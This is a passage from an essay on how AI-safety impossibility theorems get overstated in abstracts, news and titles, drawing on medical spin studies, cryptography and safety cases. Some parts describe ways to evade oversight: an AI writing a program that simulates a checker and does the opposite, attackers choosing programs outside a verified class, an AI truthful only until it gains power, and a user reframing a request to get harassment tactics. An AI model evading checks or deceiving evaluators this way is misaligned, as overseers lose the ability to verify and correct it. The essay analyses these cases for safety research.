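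Lowering the cut-off would not fix the proposition, because a fast test for exactly zero would also solve some very hard logic problems:

1. Take a logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false.
2. Build an agent that tosses n coins to choose the values, then breaks the rules if they make the formula true.
3. The agent's failure probability is 0 exactly when no choice of values makes the formula true.

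A fast test for whether the failure probability is zero would therefore also determine whether a given formula of this kind can be true. That problem is NP-complete, so the test would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. If the formula has 100 variables and only one choice of values makes it true, the agent fails with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and no realistic number of simulations would reveal the failure.

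Sampling can separate agents that never fail from those that fail at least a stated fraction of the time. With Nayebi's cut-off of 1/4, an estimate with an error below 1/4 separates a failure rate of 0 from rates of 1/2 or more. The proof guarantees only an error of at most 1/2, which is too large even for this, but more samples would reduce it enough. A stricter verifier could reject any agent that fails even once. To catch a failure rate of 1% with 99% confidence, it would need 459 noise-free runs, or about 4.6 million for a rate of one in a million.

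"Decidable" is still correct, because a program could try every possible sequence of coin tosses, but this takes exponential time. The abstract's claim that a verifier can certify safety in randomised polynomial time is wrong for the paper's definition of safety, unless those hard logic problems can be solved efficiently.

The July version also promises zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that a model is safe without revealing its weights. But in the protocol it describes, the developer sends nothing and the verifier runs the test itself, which requires having the model.

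### A limit on proving complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) bases an impossibility claim on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

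Hasan combines an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy into one string, x. His theorem is that no sound proof system can prove, for any x, the statement "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n" once n is large enough. Suppose a system could prove this for some x with n = 1,000,000. A program of perhaps 10,000 bits could then search through all proofs until it found such a statement, and print x. The complexity of x would therefore be at most 10,000 bits, which contradicts the statement.

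This argument does not use the policy. Gregory Chaitin already showed in 1974 that a proof system cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. A safety verifier needs to prove only that x complies with the policy, not anything about complexity.

Hasan's abstract nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity. This does not follow, and it is false for many simple policies. Suppose the policy is a speed limit, and the record contains a noisy camera image and the car's chosen speed. The record may be very complex, but comparing the chosen speed with the limit is enough to show whether the car complied. This example also satisfies Hasan's main assumption, that at least a fixed share of all possible records comply.

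Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision as a remedy. This is sensible, but the verifier in Hasan's theorem already checks a separate proof for each case. If the abstract's conclusion were true, some of the recommended proofs would not exist.

### Advice that an attacker can read

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI can help people with good intentions without helping those with bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but when the user claimed to be the target and asked what tactics to expect, it listed some.

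The model has three players: a defender, an attacker and an AI that advises them. The defender and attacker play a single game in which one's gain is the other's loss. The main theorem says that three conditions cannot all hold:

- the AI's advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy;
- in at least one game, the attacker cannot work out his;
- both players can read and understand the same advice.

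A small game shows why. The numbers are the defender's payoffs:

| | Attack north | Attack south |
|---|---|---|
| Guard north | 3 | 0 |
| Guard south | 1 | 2 |

The defender does best to guard the north a quarter of the time, which gives her 1.5 on average wherever the attack comes. The attacker does best to attack the north with the probability q that makes the defender's two options equally good. Solving 3q = q + 2(1 − q) gives q = 1/2. A game this small is easy to solve without help. In a large game, the hard part is finding which options to use. The defender's strategy reveals them, so the attacker then only has to solve some linear equations.

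"Harmful" has a narrow meaning here. Following the advice guarantees the defender 1.5, even if the attacker reads it. His knowledge of it hurts her only if she does something else, or if he would otherwise have made a mistake she could exploit.

The theorem describes a real trade-off only if the attacker can solve linear equations but cannot solve these games unaided. In practice, standard software can solve quite large games of this kind on a laptop. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a more convincing version, in which the defender must divide guards of different strengths between two targets. Her best strategy shows whether the guards can be split into two groups of exactly equal strength, and this can be very hard to work out.

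The same paper shows that public advice can help only the defender. In one game with four equally likely situations, knowing the situation helps the defender in two and the attacker in the other two. Always announcing the situation leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, but announcing only the two that help her raises it to 3/4.

The main title is much broader than these results. The abstract is better because it describes the three players and says the advice is public, but it doesn't mention that the main theorem covers only games of pure conflict. In the discussion, Mattsson and colleagues say the model may not fully capture the problem. They suggest ways to avoid the trade-off, such as vetting users, asking follow-up questions or encrypting the advice.

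*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) also has a broad title, but its abstract defines all three terms and limits the result to "our formal definitions". It defines a safe system, for instance, as one that never makes a false claim, so readers can see that "safe" does not have its everyday meaning.

### The headlines of autumn 2026

In early October 2026, a Ukrainian news site published a Russian-language story headed *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is proved mathematically"). It attributes the proof to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but doesn't give the study's author, title or date. The story discusses Rice's theorem, which that journal published in 1953, so the study is probably Rice's original paper.

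The story is roughly right to describe Rice's theorem as a limit on programs that analyse arbitrary code. It then concludes that nobody can prove that an AI will always behave safely. This doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, not a proof about a particular AI.

Its other argument concerns the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. According to the story, the fastest modern computer would take 8.4 quadrillion years to try every route through 30 cities, a figure that assumes about a billion routes per second. A method from 1962 avoids trying every route and takes roughly a trillion steps, or about 16 minutes at a billion steps per second. The problem does get very hard as the number of cities grows, but that doesn't show whether a particular AI system is safe.

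A month earlier, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) ("The limit of superintelligence") had made a similar unsupported inference. It repeated a report by RBC-Ukraine, which cited an English-language article from Futura. The story correctly says that no universal algorithm can check what other programs do, but then says that no AI could fully check another AI and guarantee its safety. It also presents the halting problem as a refutation of the technological singularity, the idea that self-improving machines will far surpass people. But people cannot solve the halting problem either, so a machine would not need to solve it to surpass them at every task they can do.

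*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, makes a different argument. It compares an AI that always tells the truth with one that does so only until it gains power at a particular moment. Tests before that moment cannot distinguish the two, which is a good objection to relying on behavioural tests alone. But the piece concludes that researchers can never reliably extrapolate from safe tests to dangerous situations. That conclusion also requires assuming that nothing else, such as the training process or the model's internal workings, makes one of the two AIs more likely.

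A headline can mention impossibility without suggesting a proof. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, also from October 2026, attributes the claim to Stuart Russell and includes the word "might", so readers can tell the claim is an expert's judgement.

### The case against universal checkers

The impossibility results apply to universal checkers, which people do propose. A regulator might want one tool that correctly classifies every AI system a company submits, and the halting argument shows that no such tool can exist, even with unlimited computing power. *The verification gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, correctly says that no universal algorithm can guarantee future safe behaviour. But it also claims that "absolute control" is impossible and that a safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees. A short program that blocks every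 action is a counterexample to the claim about complexity, although it would make the system useless.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* goes further, concluding that the control problem is unsolvable and that people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI. It argues that anything less than 100% is not enough when human survival is at stake. This is a serious argument about how much risk to accept, but undecidability does not imply that every particular system must be less than 100% safe.

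The defenders' best practical point is that the proof also shows how to defeat a checker. An AI that can write software could produce a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Testing the checker on ordinary programs would not reveal this weakness. The same concern applies to Nayebi's hacked agents, because an attacker can choose a program outside the class the designers verified.

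If the checker approves only programs that it can prove harmless, and its proofs are sound, it will refuse the contrary program, which then does no harm. This refusal is a false alarm, and the theorem implies that every sound checker of this kind will refuse some harmless programs. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that limitation in their proposal for hardware that runs only proven code. Nayebi doubts that people will restrict AI agents to a class that a checker can handle, and instead recommends probabilistic guarantees combined with detection and response.

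## What would keep readers calibrated

Medical researchers were measuring how far published claims exceed results well before anyone did so in AI. They call it "spin" when a report makes a treatment look beneficial although the trial's main result was not statistically significant. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues measured how common spin was in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). From 616 reports of trials published in December 2006, they selected the 72 with a clear main outcome and no significant difference on it. Two readers checked each report and found spin in 18% of titles, 58% of abstract conclusions and 43% of discussion sections.

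Researchers reporting these trials had an unusually strong reason to spin their results, so 58% is not an estimate for medical papers in general. But the habit persists, and *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of the abstracts of 93 cardiovascular trials with nonsignificant results.

Spin also changes what readers believe. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, 300 clinicians read abstracts of cancer trials, either as published or rewritten without spin. Those who read the published versions rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 and were more interested in reading the full article. This effect on perceived benefit was modest, but it was larger among patients and carers in Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health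 news*. For treatments in late-stage trials, those who read a news story with spin scored the likely benefit at 7.2, compared with 4.9 for those who read one without.

### Press releases and news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, traced exaggeration back from the news. They took 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 and compared each with the original paper and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper:

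| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated press releases did not attract significantly more coverage. For causal claims, 57% of the exaggerated releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of up to about 20 percentage points.

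These figures are correlations, so the same team ran an experiment with nine British press offices on 312 releases (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019, *Claims of causality in health news*). They edited a random selection of the releases, either matching the strength of the causal claims to the evidence or adding a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause. The press offices could reject the edits.

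In the randomised comparison, news headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had proposed to correct the claims and 52% when they had not. The difference was small partly because most releases in the comparison group were already cautious. Comparing the releases as issued gives much larger differences. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time if the release's own headline did and 32% if it did not. The limits on causal inference were mentioned in 20% of news stories if the release mentioned them and under 1% otherwise. This comparison is again only a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because journalists read press releases.

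Press offices can change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases overstated causal claims less often after the 2014 study, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the study caused the change.

### From drug trials to theorems

Some of this applies directly. In 2021, a Max Planck Institute press release exaggerated by announcing that people would be unable to control superintelligent machines, and reporters repeated the exaggeration. The "kill switch" headlines of 2016 fit the last column of the table, because news outlets used the phrase and Oxford's announcement did not.

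Medical spin, however, makes weak evidence sound strong. A correct proof is already as strong as evidence gets, and people usually exaggerate it by claiming it covers more than it does. Softer verbs would help less here than in medicine, because "AI might be impossible to contain" is still a misleading summary of a theorem about checkers that must judge every possible program. Adding a sentence about what the theorem establishes, as was done for studies, would help more.

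Abstracts may matter more now that people ask AI systems to summarise research. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate the strength of the main claim in different sections of papers from eight journals. In six of the journals, claims were weakest in the discussion. Hedging was least common in a mathematics journal and an electronics journal. Thelwall suggests this may be because mathematical content is certain and needs no hedging. An AI system that reads only the abstract of a paper with a safety theorem may treat the theorem's assumptions as certain too.

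### Overclaiming in machine-learning papers

Researchers have recently begun to measure exaggeration in AI papers too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied 18,574 papers that test language models on applied tasks. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general, although the papers tested particular models. They do not claim that any of these conclusions is wrong, since a newer model might give the same result. But going from the tested model to all AI widens a claim in the same way as going from an agent in a finite world to "any agent".

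James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a tool that compares claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in its body. They used language models to score 10,641 claims from papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, on a scale from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). As a test, they wrote several versions of one claim about an experimental paper. The version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and a cautious one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The tool detected that the proof was missing, but the test did not include the harder case, in which a real proof covers less than the abstract claims.

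Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to separate bold writing from strong results. For each of 8,485 ICLR submissions, a language model wrote 30 alternative abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles from very cautious to very bold. Another model then judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each alternative. Abstracts in theoretical subfields tended to be more restrained than those in applied ones, which is mildly reassuring for this literature. Boldness rose sharply after 2023, and Qiu, Chen and Li link this mainly to AI writing tools. In the boldest tenth of recent abstracts, an estimated 20.9% of the text was AI-written, compared with 9.0% in the most cautious tenth.

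### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist with each submission. They must first answer whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope" (*Paper Checklist*, 2026). Under the guidance, they must also state important assumptions in those sections, and may include aspirational goals as motivation if it is clear that the paper does not achieve them. For theorems, they must confirm that they have given "the full set of assumptions" and a complete, correct proof for each result, according to the checklist item reproduced in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026).

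These items address most of the problems in the earlier cases and take authors perhaps an hour. They are hard to enforce because authors grade themselves and reviewers need expertise to disagree. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), a study of whether language models can review papers, left out the item on claims because its researchers lacked the specialist knowledge to judge the right answers. Under NeurIPS's own reviewing guidelines for theory, correctness is the main criterion, but reviewers are not expected to verify every line.

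There is little evidence that checklists work. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of reviewers said the answers to an earlier NeurIPS checklist, introduced in 2019 and focused on reproducibility, were useful for evaluating the submission. Papers with many "yes" answers also had higher acceptance rates. They may have been better papers, but the pattern also gives authors a reason to answer "yes". For its 2024 conference, NeurIPS tried an AI assistant that checks authors' answers against their papers. Under its prompt, printed in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), a justified "no" is acceptable.

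The item on claims also misses titles and discussion sections. Turner and colleagues' abstract would largely satisfy the item, but they went furthest beyond their power-seeking theorem in the title and discussion.

### One assumption in the abstract

An abstract has no room for every assumption. The most useful one to include is the one that readers are most likely to take for granted and whose failure would change the conclusion. For Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the abstract could add "if training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the data". For Nayebi's theorem about many rounds, it could add "for agents that give the whole future less than an eighth of the weight of the present". Each addition takes fewer than 20 words. A reader who knows that developers train against dangerous goals, or that useful agents plan ahead, can then see the limitation immediately.

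This would catch the most common way a theorem's summary becomes too broad, but it would miss an author who chooses a harmless assumption to mention. The clinicians' trial suggests that rewording an abstract can change what experts believe, but its subject was cancer treatment. Researchers could run the same experiment with theorems by giving one group an abstract that includes the key assumption and another group the same abstract without it, then asking both whether the result applies to a deployed chatbot.

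A scope statement can list what a theorem leaves out, and LawZero's is a good example. Scope statements take little effort to write, but a long list can hide the most important exclusion. Authors can also contradict their scope statement elsewhere in the paper, so it works best when they check their title and abstract against it.

### Numbers, and the argument over "provable security"

Cryptographers had a similar dispute two decades ago. A proof of security in cryptography is usually a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first posted in 2004, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that such theorems were often less relevant to real security than they appeared and frequently led to misleading papers. One of their examples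 was OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption. Its designers published a security proof in 1994, but in 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish the strong kind of security people had attributed to it. Other researchers soon proved the version in common use secure, though their proof gave a weaker numerical guarantee.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood the purpose of theoretical research in cryptography. The case for proofs is strong, since a reduction rules out every attack within its model that would not also solve the hard problem, including attacks nobody has thought of. But Koblitz and Menezes were right that a correct reduction can still guarantee very little. Suppose the best way to factor a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the proof converts any attack of t steps into a factoring method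 that takes 2¹⁰⁰ × t steps. The proof then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2²⁸ (about 270 million) steps, which a laptop can perform in about a second. Cryptographers who work on "concrete security" publish these multipliers so that engineers can choose keys long enough to compensate.

AI safety papers could work through one numerical instance of each bound. Doing this for Nayebi's guarantee of net benefit would have shown that the guarantee permits no error. The exercise takes a page at most. Authors might choose flattering numbers, so they should also state when the bound becomes vacuous. LawZero's bound of C × R becomes vacuous when training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors by 1/R.

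Cryptography is now an explicit model for some AI safety researchers. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan started RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, with Adam Tauman Kalai, a former OpenAI safety researcher. They want precise definitions of safety and "maps of what is and is not achievable under explicit assumptions". The comparison is encouraging but limited. Anyone can test the assumption that factoring is hard by trying to factor a large number, and many people have tried for decades, but no comparable public test exists for the assumption that an operator will notice every harmful action.

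### Assumptions written for inspection

The seL4 project, which develops a verified operating-system kernel, publishes a list of what its proof assumes. The original proof assumed a correct compiler, correct hand-written assembly and start-up code, and hardware that behaves as specified. Devices that can write directly to memory must be switched off or trusted, and the proof of correctness does not cover information that leaks through timing. Engineers can use the list to decide what else to test, and researchers can use it to choose what to prove next. For some processors, the project has since removed the compiler from the list by proving that the compiled program matches the source code.

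Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* takes the same approach to a hypothetical AI whose main goal is to press its own off button. Conitzer explains the practical worry behind each of the theorem's four assumptions. One assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous capability and make sure that it also gives the AI a way to press the button. Another fails if capabilities jump from harmless to dangerous in one step, so a developer who sees sudden jumps between generations of models has a reason to reject the conclusion, even if the other assumptions are convincing.

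Conitzer also discusses the danger that people could come to depend on an AI that suddenly finds a way to shut itself down, which the theorem does not address. In the abstract, Conitzer promises only to discuss whether and when the proposal would be a good idea. Stating assumptions openly risks making a result look weak next to a paper that leaves similar ones unstated.

### What a proof checker confirms

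A proof checker such as Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, but it doesn't confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, as with the Erdős problem. It also doesn't check whether the hypotheses are reasonable or the result is worth proving, as Coretto explains in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026). An author can also use the command "sorry" in place of a missing step. Lean then accepts the file with a warning and records that the theorem depends on an unproved step.

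Formalising a proof helps because every hypothesis must be stated. Coretto formalised five classical results in statistics and found that the proofs used 32 mathematical conditions. The standard sources stated 22 of them and took nine for granted. In the remaining case, a textbook argument had a small gap that statisticians already knew how to repair. It applied the law of large numbers at a point that depends on the data, which the simple version of the law does not cover. Coretto chose the five results to illustrate such problems, so the counts don't show how common the problems are.

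Formal statements can also differ from the claims they are meant to support. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time under a smooth external force. The company released a Lean proof with the paper. Coretto reports that Bastounis and colleagues argued that the Lean theorem establishes less than the paper claims. The dispute is about what the statement means, which Lean cannot check.

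A proof checker would have rejected Nayebi's proof that a verifier can quickly decide whether an agent's failure probability is exactly zero. But it would accept a correct formal version of Hasan's complexity theorem, even though the abstract's conclusion about safety verifiers is false. It would also accept a theorem whose hypotheses no system could satisfy. Formalisation used to take so much labour that few authors attempted it, but AI has greatly reduced that labour. People still have to compare the formal definitions with the abstract, and authors can help by printing the formal statement beside its plain-English version.

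### Revision notes

Authors often improve their claims between versions, but readers of the new version may not notice the change. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) handles this well by stating in its NeurIPS checklist that some claims from the first version "did not survive their own controls" and citing the sections that name and withdraw them. A reader who remembers an old claim can then check whether it was withdrawn.

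A revision note can correct an interpretation even when the theorem is right, as Turner's later footnote did, but only if readers see it. Notes should therefore go on the first page and in the description on the preprint's web page. They are somewhat embarrassing for authors, and they don't reach people who read only the first version or correct later papers that have already copied its claims.

### Safety cases

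None of these norms connects a theorem to a particular machine. Engineers do that with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Several AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies.

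The theorem about keeping a safe distance between cars shows how a proof could fit in. Suppose a company claims that its car, following at 108 km/h with a gap of 70 metres, will not hit the vehicle ahead. The theorem supports that claim only if the company can also support the assumptions, and an illustrative safety case might include these entries:

| Assumption | Evidence | When to check again |
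|---|---|---|
| The car responds within 0.3 seconds | Timing tests of sensors and software | After every software update |
| It can brake at 4 m/s² | Tests on wet roads with worn brake pads | At every service |
| The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Traffic and crash data | When crash reports show harder stops |
| The sensors measure the gap and speeds correctly | Comparison with reference instruments | After repairs or a change of sensor |

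The proof links the table's entries to the claim, and most of the work goes into the evidence. A similar table for Nayebi's framework would need evidence that an assistant cannot build a successor with different values, and no such evidence exists yet.

Feakins and colleagues criticise many AI safety cases for starting too late. Developers test a finished model, find no dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their products, but their argument for safety rests on decisions they made throughout the design. In one AI example, a safety case used only test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without explaining why the tests were sufficient. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has built.

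Safety cases are expensive to write and maintain. The main evidence for them is their long use in dangerous industries. This evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison because those industries also have inspectors, accident investigations and decades of operating data. Feakins and colleagues point out that the precedent supports AI safety cases only if developers also adopt the methods those industries use.

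### Do caveats bury useful results?

The health-news studies give some reason to doubt that warnings about a theorem's limits would leave a paper unread or lead readers to dismiss a useful result, as researchers may object. In the randomised comparison by Adams and colleagues, 53% of releases led to news coverage when the researchers had proposed a sentence about causality and 56% when they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among releases as issued, 66% of those with such a sentence received coverage, compared with 52% of those without, though this may reflect other differences between them.

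In machine learning, however, Qiu and colleagues found that each one-point increase in an abstract's boldness score, on a scale from about −5 to 5, was associated with about 24 more citations, after adjusting for review scores, year and subfield. Bolder papers also received more media attention. Their definition of a weaker style includes specifying when a result applies and what it requires, which a good abstract for a theorem should do. The study cannot show that boldness caused the extra citations, since review scores are a rough measure of quality and authors may write more boldly about results they expect to matter. Still, it is reasonable for an author to worry that a more careful abstract will get less attention.

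The objection is strongest against long lists of warnings. Adams and colleagues tested a single added sentence, so their results don't show that a paragraph of caveats would work as well. This is a reason to put one decisive assumption in the abstract and leave the rest to the scope statement. A paper with such an abstract may get fewer citations, but it is probably no less likely to be accepted at a conference, because Qiu and colleagues found almost no correlation between boldness and reviewers' scores.
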